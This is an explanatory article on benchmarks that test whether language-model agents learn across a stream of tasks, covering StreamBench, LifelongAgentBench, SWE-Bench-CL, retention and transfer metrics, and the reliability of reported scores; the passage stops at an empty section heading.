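# Lifelong learning benchmarks for language-model agents

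## What does it mean for a language-model agent to keep learning?

Lifelong learning benchmarks for language-model agents give an agent a sequence of tasks and measure whether the earlier ones make it better at the later ones. The older name for the subject is continual learning, and most papers use the two terms interchangeably. People learn this way without much thought. A new employee spends the first week finding out where the records are, and a month later no longer has to look. A language-model agent does not learn this way by default.

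### Agents, harnesses and the context window

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed afterwards. Text enters the model in small units called tokens, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. When it answers, the model can draw only on its weights and the text in its context window.

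An agent is a language model that acts in steps, through tools or an environment, to complete a task. The model only produces text, so it needs software around it, called the harness, to run its actions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. If the model writes a database query, the harness runs the query, puts the result into the model's context window and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness matters for learning because, as long as the model's weights stay fixed, whatever the agent keeps has to pass through it.

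When a session ends, the window empties. The next session starts with the same weights and, in the words of Anthropic engineers whom VentureBeat quotes, "no memory of what came before". Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024), in *StreamBench*, give a compact way to see what could change this. They write the agent's output as

$$\hat{y} = f(p(x, r(M)) \mid \theta)$$

where $x$ is the task, $M$ an external memory, $r$ the retriever that picks material out of that memory, $p$ the template that lays out the prompt, and $\theta$ the weights. Experience can affect the next answer only by changing $p$, $r$, $M$ or $\theta$. If all four stay as they were, the agent meets its hundredth task exactly as it would have met its first.

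An agent's accumulated state is everything it carries from one task to the next. Researchers often run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once keeping this state (a stateful run) and once wiping it before each task (a stateless run).

### Five ways to get from Monday to Friday

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes a test in which an agent answers questions about a database of Amazon product reviews without being told how it is laid out. The researchers deliberately made the layout awkward. Electronics reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, a column named vrf marks verified purchases, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but dollars for the other product groups.

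Suppose a user asks such an agent on Monday how many verified purchases there are in electronics. The agent lists the tables, looks into a few of them, works out what vrf means and answers. It also notices that a price of 4999 must mean $49.99. On Friday the user asks how many verified purchases were of electronics costing more than $50. An agent that starts afresh has to find the tables again. It may also search for prices above 50, which would return everything that costs more than 50 cents.

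The simplest approach is to carry over everything. In full-history learning, which papers call naive in-context learning, the harness puts Monday's entire session, including every query and result, into the context window before Friday's question. Nothing is missing, but the model has to pick out the two or three lines that matter, and a busy week's history may not fit in the window.

Alternatively, the agent can write notes for itself. Here it needs only three short lines, recording where the electronics reviews are, what vrf means, and that electronics prices are in cents, and these take up almost no room on Friday. But the agent has to judge on Monday what will matter later, and a careless note such as "prices are in cents" would make it answer every future question about office products wrongly.

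With retrieved records, the harness keeps Monday's material in a searchable store and retrieves only the parts that resemble the new task, so the agent sees the fact about cents on Friday only if the search finds it. The harness usually turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It then does the same with Friday's question and fetches the nearest records. Mem0, one of the memory systems that Asawa and colleagues tested, extracts short memories at each step, and in their set-up it returned the ten most relevant.

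A skill library holds procedures or programs instead of facts. After Monday's work, the agent might save a small function that takes a product group and a price in dollars, chooses the right table, converts to cents if necessary, and returns a count. On Friday it calls the function and doesn't have to reason about units. If the function contains a mistake, the agent repeats the mistake with every call.

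Weight updates are the fifth carrier, and the only one that stores no text. If someone trains the model further on Monday's session, it can write the correct query on Friday with nothing about Monday in its context window. In their survey *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this parametric memory. They list it alongside working memory (the material in use at the moment), episodic memory (past events) and semantic memory (an outside store of knowledge).

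Most work on agents has avoided weight updates, for reasons that Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave early on in *ExpeL*. Further training is expensive, can damage the model's general abilities, and is impossible for outsiders when a company keeps the weights private. The paper also points out that people can read, correct or delete a text memory, which is much harder with a retrained model. Wu and colleagues and Asawa and colleagues both left weight updates out of their first experiments, so the scores from those two benchmarks measure learning through text. Builders also mix the carriers freely. Finding out which works best takes experiments, and plain full history has done better than its simplicity would suggest.

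### Retention, transfer, plasticity and stability

Retention is how much of an earlier ability the agent keeps after moving on to other tasks, and forgetting is how much it loses. If the agent learns on Monday to convert electronics prices from cents, works on office products from Tuesday to Thursday, and still converts electronics prices on Friday, it has retained the lesson.

Transfer is the effect of experience on tasks other than the one it came from. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier experience on later tasks, such as when exploration on Monday reduces the exploration needed on Friday. It can be harmful, for instance if the agent starts dividing office-product prices by a hundred as well. Backward transfer is the effect of later experience on earlier tasks. Something the agent works out on Wednesday might improve its answer to Monday's question if the user asked it again. But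 after three days of dollar prices, the agent might begin to read electronics prices as dollars, which is negative backward transfer, also called forgetting. Researchers measure transfer with formulas that compare scores on the same task at different points in the sequence.

Plasticity is the capacity to take in new information, and stability is the capacity to keep and reuse old information. The two conflict, and Zheng and colleagues describe this stability-plasticity dilemma as the central difficulty of lifelong learning. An agent that rewrites its notes after every query is plastic but not very stable. If it never revises them, it is stable but will keep using a column after an administrator has replaced it. The database test includes such a change. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), which reuses the same stream of questions, describes an unannounced migration after question 20 that renames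 tables and splits columns, so some of what the agent correctly learned is no longer true.

### Forgetting when the weights never change

In the older literature, forgetting means that new training has damaged knowledge stored in the weights. An agent with fixed weights cannot forget in that sense, but it can still become unable to use what it learned, in at least three ways.

If an agent stores a record but doesn't retrieve it into its context window, it has for practical purposes forgotten it. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of retrieval with an agent that kept a pool of its past successes in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and looked up a few of them before each new task. The agent completed 59% of tasks when it retrieved the successes most similar to the new task. When it retrieved them at random, it completed 42.5%, barely more than the 40% completed by an agent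 with no such memory.

The harness or the agent itself may also have overwritten or deleted the record. Some designs do this deliberately to save room. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the agent's last one to three written lessons, so new lessons eventually replace old ones. In *ExpeL*, the model votes on its own list of rules. Each rule starts with a count of two, which votes from later episodes raise or lower, and is deleted when the count reaches zero. The voting removes bad rules, but two unlucky episodes are enough to delete a useful one.

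Finally, later material can crowd out the record even while the record is still in the window. Anthropic's engineers write of a model's "finite attention budget" and recommend giving it the smallest set of useful tokens. In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, an increasing number of its own recent successes before each task. On operating-system tasks, its success rate was 0.43 with none, 0.50 with four or sixteen, and 0.42 with thirty-two. Crowding is not inevitable, though, since the same model's success rate on database tasks rose from 0.19 with no examples to 0.78 with sixty-four. Models with longer windows may well handle long histories better.

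Unlike damage to the weights, a failed search leaves the record intact, so a better search can still find it, but a deleted note is lost unless someone kept a copy.

### Recalling a fact and doing a task better

Many tests of agent memory measure something narrower than learning. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, LoCoMo, a set of conversations that average 600 turns and span up to 32 sessions. Two language-model agents, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, generate the conversations, and human annotators correct them. The model being tested must then answer questions about what the speakers said, summarise the events in their lives, and continue the conversation consistently.

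For the database, a question in this style would be "In what unit does the database store electronics prices?" An agent can answer it correctly by finding Monday's record. Friday's question requires the agent to apply that old fact to a new problem, since the answer isn't in the record. An agent that can say "cents" when asked may still write a query for prices above 50. Conversely, a model with updated weights might write the correct query without being able to report anything that happened on Monday.

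Asawa and colleagues object that LoCoMo and similar tests check how faithfully a system recalls a conversation, but not whether it improves at related tasks. Their own measure rewards an agent for needing fewer exploratory queries. A correct answer after $q$ queries, out of an allowance of 15, scores $1 - q/15$, and a wrong answer scores zero. For a question about verified electronics purchases, they expect an agent that remembers the relevant table and column to need one query, scoring 0.93, and an agent starting afresh to need two or three, scoring 0.87 or 0.80.

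Recall still matters, since an agent that learns through text cannot apply a note it fails to find. But good recall of stated facts is weak evidence of other abilities. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), an extension of LoCoMo, compares several kinds of memory as a conversation gets longer. Memory for a single, localised fact stayed robust, while memory for events spread over time declined steadily. The paper also tests whether replies respect constraints from earlier in the dialogue, an ability it calls cognitive memory, and this collapsed quickly. A benchmark that tested only recall of single facts would not have shown either decline.

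### From catastrophic forgetting to agents that take notes

According to the survey by Zheng and colleagues, research on lifelong learning dates to the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers identified catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose what it knew when trained on new data. Early remedies included replaying old examples during the new training and giving the network extra capacity for new tasks. Methods from the 2010s include elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. In all this work, researchers assumed that learning means changing weights. In 2023, three groups instead had agents store their experience as text or code.

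In *Reflexion*, the earliest example, an agent attempts a task and an evaluator judges the attempt. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Shinn and colleagues' agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks this way over twelve rounds, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven. Because the agent was retrying tasks it had already failed, the result provides little evidence about whether a lesson from one task helps with another.

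*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) came closer to that with an agent that played Minecraft using OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights were never changed. When the agent completed a task, it saved the program that had worked, and before each new task it looked up the five most relevant programs. The researchers then moved it to a new world with an empty inventory and set it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. With its library, the agent succeeded every time, in about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, it still succeeded in eleven of the twelve attempts but took 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mostly made it faster.

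*ExpeL* separated practice from the test. The agent first practised on a set of training tasks, with retries as in Reflexion, and drew general rules from its successes and failures. It then got a single attempt at each new task, with the rules and a few similar successes in its context window. Zhao and colleagues also used a few examples to adapt the rules from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia, to FEVER, a fact-checking task. The agent with these rules reached 70% accuracy on FEVER, compared with 63% for an agent without them, which is modest forward transfer.

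Each of these papers introduced a method and tested it in its own set-up, which made the methods hard to compare. In June 2024 Wu and colleagues published *StreamBench*, to their knowledge the first benchmark to test agents on a stream of inputs across a wide range of tasks, with only right-or-wrong feedback on each answer to learn from.

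## How did the first benchmarks test learning over a stream of tasks?

Wu and colleagues built StreamBench from seven ordinary test sets, in which a model answers each question independently of the others. They shuffled each set and gave it to the model one item at a time. After each answer, the model is told whether it was right and can change its memory or prompt before the next item, but it is never shown the correct answer. The researchers chose this minimal feedback because users can easily press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, whereas writing out the correct code or diagnosis every time would cost too much.

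### StreamBench

In three of the seven sets, the model writes queries in SQL, the standard language for databases: Spider (2,147 questions), CoSQL (1,007) and BIRD (1,534). DS-1000 has 1,000 Python problems, and ToolBench has 750 requests that the model turns into calls to online tools. In DDXPlus, the model reads 1,764 patient profiles and picks one of 49 diagnoses for each. The last set is a sample of 1,500 questions from HotpotQA. A model's score on a set is its average over the whole stream, including the early items, when its memory is nearly empty.

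Wu and colleagues compared four ways of learning from the stream. GrowPrompt puts the model's most recent answers in the prompt, each marked right or wrong. MemPrompt stores every past answer with the same marks and retrieves the ones whose questions most resemble the new question. Self-StreamICL retrieves in the same way but stores only the right answers. In MAM-StreamICL, three models take turns answering and share one store of right answers. Each method puts 16 past items in the prompt, or four on DS-1000 and HotpotQA, where the items are longer.

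The main experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, three inexpensive models from early 2024. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which shows the accuracy of a single run in which the three models took turns. "Fixed examples" means that the prompt included a few correct question-and-answer pairs set in advance, and the model kept nothing from the stream.

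| Test set | No examples | Fixed examples | MemPrompt | Self-StreamICL | MAM-StreamICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 67.9 | 68.6 | 70.8 | 74.6 | 75.7 |
| CoSQL | 50.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| BIRD | 29.6 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 35.3 | 36.4 |
| DS-1000 | 37.7 | 33.3 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 43.1 |
| ToolBench | 61.4 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 71.3 | 75.9 |
| DDXPlus | 52.9 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 70.6 | 83.5 |
| HotpotQA | 48.5 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 55.2 |

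Self-StreamICL beat the model without examples on every dataset, by 4 to 18 points, but part of that gain came from having any examples at all. Its lead over the model with fixed examples was less than 2 points on HotpotQA and less than 3 on ToolBench, though almost 10 on DDXPlus. Self-StreamICL also had an advantage besides experience, because it chose the stored answers most similar to each new question. A model that retrieved similar examples from an existing training set might have done just as well without learning from the stream, but the paper's baselines do not include one.

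Storing wrong answers could lower accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 41.5% of the DS-1000 problems with no memory, 29.4% with MemPrompt and 41.9% with Self-StreamICL. When the researchers showed the models only their wrong answers, each labelled as wrong, accuracy sometimes fell below that of a model with no memory. Showing them only right answers consistently improved accuracy.

Sharing a memory helped most with diagnosis, where the three models had different weaknesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised acute rhinosinusitis well but was poor at recognising the chronic form, which Claude 3 Haiku could identify. The models reached 83.5% when they took turns and shared a memory. When they still took turns but each could read only its own past answers, they scored 65.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo), 72.1% (Gemini 1.0 Pro) and 81.5% (Claude 3 Haiku).

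Wu and colleagues also tested whether a stronger model would still benefit. Self-StreamICL raised the score of GPT-4o (August 2024 version) from 70.6% to 92.0% on DDXPlus, but only from 65.5% to 67.0% on HotpotQA. In another test, they sorted the BIRD questions by database, so that the subject changed abruptly ten times during the stream. GPT-4o scored 43.1% in this order and 42.6% in the shuffled one. This was a mild test of adaptation, because a change of database makes the older stored answers less useful but not false.

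*Evo-Memory* (2025), which introduced a later benchmark, criticises StreamBench for measuring mainly the retention of facts. That seems too harsh for DDXPlus, where the model has to judge a new patient by comparison with earlier ones. The criticism is fairer about what the model stores, because in most of the tasks it answers in one go and its memory holds only questions and answers, without the steps between them. StreamBench also never returns to an earlier item, so it cannot detect forgetting.

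### LifelongAgentBench

Zheng and colleagues released LifelongAgentBench, a set of multi-step tasks for agents, in May 2025. It has 500 database tasks, 500 operating-system tasks and 396 tasks on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between people, places and things. In a database task, the agent has three rounds to query or change a table. In an operating-system task, it writes commands in Bash, the usual command language of Linux, and a script checks whether the machine ends up in the right state. In a knowledge-graph task, it follows links one at a time to answer a question, such as how many characters appear on the cover of a Tintin book.

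Zheng and colleagues wanted experience on one task to be useful for others, so they built the tasks from named skills. The database tasks use 22 SQL skills, such as sorting by one column or nesting one query inside another, and the operating-system tasks use 29 Bash commands. For each database task, the researchers sampled a combination of skills, favouring rare ones, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a task to match. They kept 500 of the 1,306 generated tasks and made sure every skill occurred at least 20 times.

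The skill lists also give a number for how related two tasks are. If $a_m$ is the share of task $m$'s skills that task $n$ also uses, and $a_n$ is the share of task $n$'s skills that task $m$ also uses, their relatedness is the harmonic mean of the two shares:

$$\frac{2\,a_m a_n}{a_m + a_n}$$

One sample task asks the agent to mark an experiment as completed and record 48 hours spent on it. Its two skills are updating a record and filtering by a single condition. Another asks for the available vehicles, with the most expensive first, and has three skills: selecting data, sorting by one column and filtering by a single condition. The tasks share only the filter, so the shares are 1/2 and 1/3, and the relatedness is

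$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac13} = 0.4$$

Doubling the number of shared skills and dividing by the combined length of the two lists gives the same result, here 2/5. The formula gives every skill the same weight, so any two tasks that read data count as related because both use SELECT, the most basic command in SQL.

Agents in the benchmark learn through experience replay. Before each new task, the harness puts every step of the agent's most recent successful attempts into the prompt, regardless of how related they are to the new task. The gain from experience is the difference between a run with replayed attempts and a stateless run, which has none. The next table shows success rates on the database tasks for six open models from 2024 and early 2025, by number of replayed attempts. A dash means the run exceeded GPU memory.

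| Model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.35 | – | – | – |

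Zheng and colleagues write that replay consistently improves performance, which holds for the Llama models here but not for Qwen2.5-32B. Its score fell from 0.82 without replay to 0.74 with 32 replayed attempts, and was below 0.82 at every replay size. Llama-3.1-70B started at almost the same level and improved to 0.90, so a high starting score does not explain the difference.

On operating-system tasks, Llama-3.1-8B gained much less. Its success rate peaked at 0.50 before longer histories cancelled the gain. On the knowledge graph, its success rate rose from 0.28 to 0.35 with one replayed attempt, and sixteen were too long to run. Replay helped there mainly when the solution was short. In a breakdown by solution length, sixteen replayed attempts raised success from 0.48 to 0.84 on two-step questions, but only from 0.04 to 0.08 on seven-step questions.

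Most of Llama-3.1-8B's large gain on databases came from the first four attempts, which took the model from 0.19 to 0.73. Qwen2.5-7B, a slightly smaller model, scored 0.74 with no experience, so the tasks required little that a model of this size lacked, apart from strict formatting. The agent must put each query in a code block on a single line and give its final answer in a fixed pattern, and a reply that matches neither format fails immediately. Format violations are one of the four kinds of failure that the paper describes. Since every replayed success shows the correct format, Llama-3.1-8B may have learned mostly how to format its replies. A count of format failures at each replay size would show whether it did.

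The choice of tasks also favoured replay somewhat. In early trials, past attempts helped little with operating-system tasks of eight commands or fewer, and the researchers left those tasks out. The remaining tasks, with nine to twelve commands, show the effect of learning more clearly, but they probably overstate how much replay would help with an ordinary mix of work.

### Group self-consistency

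Replaying more attempts makes the prompt longer, and on the knowledge graph sixteen attempts came to more than 56,000 tokens. Zheng and colleagues proposed group self-consistency to deal with this. If the agent has sixteen past successes to draw on, the harness might split them into four groups of four. It then gives the model the new task four times, each time with a different group in the prompt, and the agent uses the most common response. An irrelevant or confusing attempt can therefore affect only the response from its own group.

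Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.61 on databases with sixteen attempts in a single prompt and an average input of 17,874 tokens. Splitting the attempts into four groups raised the score to 0.70 and cut the average input to 6,008 tokens. With sixteen groups of one attempt each, the score was 0.75 and the average input was 2,888 tokens. On the knowledge graph, sixteen groups cut the average input from 56,409 tokens to 11,002, while accuracy rose from 0.32 to 0.34.

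These token counts appear to be per prompt, since a prompt with a single past attempt already takes 1,773 tokens on the database tasks. If so, sixteen prompts of 2,888 tokens total about 46,000 tokens, more than two and a half times as many as the single long prompt. Grouping would then reduce peak memory use, which matters on a small machine, but increase the total text the model has to process.

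The accuracy gains may also come partly from voting, which can improve accuracy even when none of the answers draws on past experience. The experiment did not test voting without experience. Splitting sixteen past attempts into sixteen groups raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on databases from 0.72 to 0.77, but the model scored 0.76 with no past attempts and no voting, so grouping mostly undid the harm from replay. On the knowledge graph, grouping raised the same model's accuracy from 0.19 to 0.36, well above the 0.22 it scored without experience.

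### Two sets of scores that disagree

The grouping experiment includes runs that put all the attempts in one prompt. Several of these runs do not match the main results, even though the model, the tasks and the number of attempts are nominally the same.

| Model and tasks | Experiment | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, database | Main results | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
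| | Grouping | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, database | Main results | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.35 | – |
| | Grouping | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge graph | Main results | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 | – |
| | Grouping | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The paper's main text does not explain the differences. If both database runs used all 500 tasks and each task were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points, but some of these gaps are above ten. However, a lucky early success goes into the prompts for later tasks, so the tasks are not independent and larger gaps are possible. The set-up must also have differed somehow, since runs with sixteen attempts ran out of memory in one experiment and finished in the other.

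The discrepancy affects whether grouping appears to help. Group self-consistency raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on databases from 0.61 to 0.75 compared with its own ungrouped run. But the main results list 0.75 for the same sixteen attempts in a single prompt, so grouping did not improve on that score.

In the first failure that Zheng and colleagues analyse, an agent noticed an error in its query, corrected it and submitted ten rows that, by their account, met the requirements. The benchmark still marked the task as failed. They attribute the failure to the wasted first query, although their scoring rule compares only the final answer with the correct one. Either the marking or the explanation must be wrong. One case is little evidence about the other 499 tasks, but it is a reason for some caution about small differences between methods.

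### Familiar skills and a clean environment

Very little persists between tasks in LifelongAgentBench, which limits what an agent can learn. The harness creates a new table for each database task and deletes it afterwards. It also destroys the operating system's container, a sealed-off copy of Linux, after every task and starts another from the original image. An agent therefore can't learn where a particular company keeps its records, as it could in Asawa and colleagues' database of product reviews, because what it finds out about one table doesn't carry over to the next. It can only get better at the general skills, the answer format and the typical style of the tasks.

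Most models already have the general skills, since SQL and Bash are decades old and common in the public text used in pretraining. Asawa and colleagues also object that benchmarks built on named skills never require an agent to discover hidden structure in its environment, so they designed tasks that do. One benefit of the resets is that a mistake on one task cannot damage the next, so any change in the score must come from the agent's own accumulated state.

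Zheng and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to study catastrophic forgetting, but the score they report is the success rate, with each task run once. If an agent fails more often near the end of the stream, it may have lost an earlier skill, or the later tasks may be harder. Telling these apart requires retesting the agent on old tasks. *PATH-Bench* (2026) did this with 50 LifelongAgentBench tasks, testing agents on all of them after every step. It also found that the ranking of the agents changed with the order of the tasks.

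Researchers still use the benchmark, though not always as a stream. *Mem-π* (2026) splits the database and operating-system tasks 7 to 3 into training and test sets, and scores agents on the test set. This shows whether experience carries over to new tasks, but the agent no longer learns throughout the test. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) keeps the original arrangement in all three environments. The agent starts with an empty memory that holds at most 64 items, and can retrieve only one item per task. The paper again measures effectiveness by success rate.

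### SWE-Bench-CL

Software projects avoid some of these problems, because the code persists and a developer who has fixed one bug knows more about where to look for the next. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) builds on this by arranging issues from SWE-bench Verified into sequences. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problem reports, or issues, from public Python projects on GitHub, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. *SWE-Bench-CL* uses 273 of them, in eight sequences that each come from a single project. Django and SymPy have 50 issues each, and pytest has the fewest, with 19.

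Joshi and colleagues describe the order within each sequence as chronological, but they also sort the issues by how long a human would need to fix them, easiest first. The two orders agree only if a project's issues got harder over time or are all equally hard, as in Django, where every issue should take less than 15 minutes. In the other projects, an agent might get an easy issue from a later version of the code before a hard one from an earlier version.

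It is also uncertain how much an agent can learn about one issue from another. In 100 of the 273 cases, the fix changes a file that another fix in the sequence also changes. The proportion ranges from 13% in scikit-learn to 59% in xarray. The fixes share little text, with an average overlap of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent could still learn how a project is organised, but it could rarely copy an earlier fix.

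Irrelevant experience might instead do harm. To test this, Joshi and colleagues added an unrelated issue and its fix to the prompt before the task, then compared the model's solution with the one it wrote without them. The solutions differed in meaning by about 0.45 on average, where 0 means no difference. This shows that the model is sensitive to its context, but not that its solutions got worse, because the measure doesn't include whether the code works.

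The most ambitious part of the design is its measurement of forgetting. After every new issue, the agent should try again at all the issues it has already met. Comparing the scores over time gives measures of forgetting, forward transfer and backward transfer. One of the proposed summary scores combines plasticity and stability. Plasticity, $P$, is the average success rate on each issue immediately after the agent has worked on it, and stability, $S$, is one minus the average forgetting. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

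$$\text{CL-F1} = \frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

An agent that solves 40% of the issues at first and then loses 10 percentage points has $P = 0.4$ and $S = 0.9$, which gives 0.55. An agent that solves only 10% but forgets nothing scores 0.18, so perfect retention doesn't make up for solving few issues.

Because of this retesting, a sequence of 50 issues requires 1,275 attempts, and the eight sequences together require 5,359, about twenty times as many as a single pass through the 273 issues.

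Joshi and colleagues did not carry out that evaluation. They had several models, including CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-3-12B, Mistral-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write a fix for each issue, with and without retrieved notes on earlier attempts. They checked the fixes with the standard SWE-bench software, which did not support the Verified set and often failed to run properly. Pass rates were generally below 8.5%, and memory made no difference or made the results slightly worse. The researchers call these results inconclusive. Most of the recorded attempts had failed, so the memory may have contained little useful information. They then designed an agent that could search, edit and test code, but described its full evaluation as "ongoing" and reported no measurements of forgetting, transfer or CL-F1. When the paper appeared, they had not yet tested their prediction that memory would improve both accuracy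 and retention.

Later work has run the original set as a stream. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) runs an agent through all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, starting with an empty memory, and counts the steps the agent spends writing memories toward its step limit for each issue. It scores only one attempt at each issue, so it doesn't measure forgetting.

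Another problem is that many newer models have already seen the code for these issues. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested this by giving models an issue's identifier and a few pieces of its description, with no access to the project. Human experts revealed more of the description in each round and checked whether the model produced details it had not yet been given. Every model tested showed clear signs of leaked data on more than 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and could recall the fix or its tests for more than 18%. An agent that solves one of these issues late in a sequence may therefore be drawing on its training data rather than the earlier issues. A stateless run has the same advantage, so the leak does not by itself create a false gain, but it leaves fewer issues on which experience could help.

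## How are retention and transfer measured?

Researchers separate learning from forgetting by testing an agent on the same tasks at several points in a stream, as Joshi and colleagues planned to do with software issues. The formulas for comparing the results come from older research on neural networks that learn by changing their weights.

### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained networks on a series of tasks, each with its own training examples and a separate test set. After each task, they tested the network on all the tasks, including the ones it had not reached yet. The results form a square matrix $R$, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after learning task $i$. For $T$ tasks, they defined three summary numbers:

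$$\text{Average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

$$\text{Backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

$$\text{Forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right)$$

Average accuracy is the mean score across all tasks after the network has learned the last one. Backward transfer compares the final score on each task with the score right after the network learned it. Forward transfer compares the score on each task just before the network learns it with $b_i$, the score of a network with random weights.

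Suppose a network learns three tasks, with these accuracies in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 25 | 20 |
| After task 1 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| After task 2 | 70 | 75 | 35 |
| After task 3 | 60 | 78 | 85 |

$$\text{Average accuracy} = \frac{60+78+85}{3} = 74.3$$

$$\text{Backward transfer} = \frac{(60-80)+(78-75)}{2} = -8.5$$

$$\text{Forward transfer} = \frac{(30-25)+(35-20)}{2} = +10$$

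The backward transfer of −8.5 is the average of a 20-point loss on task 1 and a 3-point gain on task 2. The forward transfer of +10 means the network had a head start on tasks 2 and 3, but it doesn't show how quickly the network then learned them. To measure this, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often and plotting each column of the matrix as a learning curve.

If the network had scored only 60 on task 1 right after learning it, and 78 on task 2, its average accuracy would still be 74.3 but its backward transfer would be zero. It would have forgotten less only because it had learned less. A network that learns nothing also has zero backward transfer, so backward transfer means little without average accuracy.

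Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report a similar case. They trained networks on 20 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. An ordinary network ended with an average accuracy of 53% and backward transfer of −8 points. A network whose weights were protected by elastic weight consolidation ended with 55% and −19 points. The protected network seems to have forgotten more, but judging from these figures, it had scored about 73% on each task right after learning it, compared with 61% for the ordinary one. Using a separate small network for each task gave 56% accuracy and no backward transfer, since the networks shared nothing and could not interfere with one another.

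### Filling the matrix with agents

A language-model agent has no untrained state comparable to random weights, because the model can already do many of the tasks. The natural baseline is therefore its stateless score. Some benchmarks also report a normalised gain, which adjusts for the model's initial ability.

Testing also costs far more. Testing an agent on all 50 tasks after it learns each one produces a matrix of 2,500 scores, and the agent may need dozens of steps to produce each score. Researchers can save money by retesting only a small set of probe tasks or retesting at only a few points in the task sequence.

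Testing can also change the agent. Researchers leave a network's weights alone when they test it, but an agent that writes notes after every task will write notes about the test as well, and may do better next time because of them. Researchers can avoid this by freezing the memory, or by testing a copy of the agent and then discarding it. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) uses a frozen memory on two benchmarks and, on a third, lets each completed task update the memory for the next. A frozen memory gives a clean measurement of the agent at one moment. Updating the memory shows the agent learning, but each test can then affect the results of later ones.

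Agents often get different results on identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agents on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's choice of words least random. Backward transfer is a difference between two scores, so it is noisier than either. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the two are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is about 2.1 points. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a power analysis of these runs showed that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

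Results on single tasks are even less reliable. In *AgentLens* (2026), the same coding agent attempted each of 32 test cases five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. If an agent solves one of those 16 early in a stream and fails it later, it may not have forgotten anything.

### Five modes in AgentMemoryBench

*Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting*, a workshop paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, introduced AgentMemoryBench. The benchmark's five evaluation modes measure improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation and the handling of conflicting knowledge. Its tasks include using tools through code, acting in a simulated environment, navigating websites and holding long conversations.

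The benchmark also combines two kinds of memory that researchers usually test separately. System memory holds experience of how to do tasks, and personal memory holds what the agent knows about its user. A mixed stream might require an agent to learn how a website's search works while remembering that its user never flies. The experiments exposed limitations of designs that use a single memory for both. These limitations arise when the two kinds of work alternate, so separate tests would not reveal them. The paper's own system, MEMs, keeps two stores and uses a small component to select which to read and update.

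### Online gains that disappear on unseen tasks

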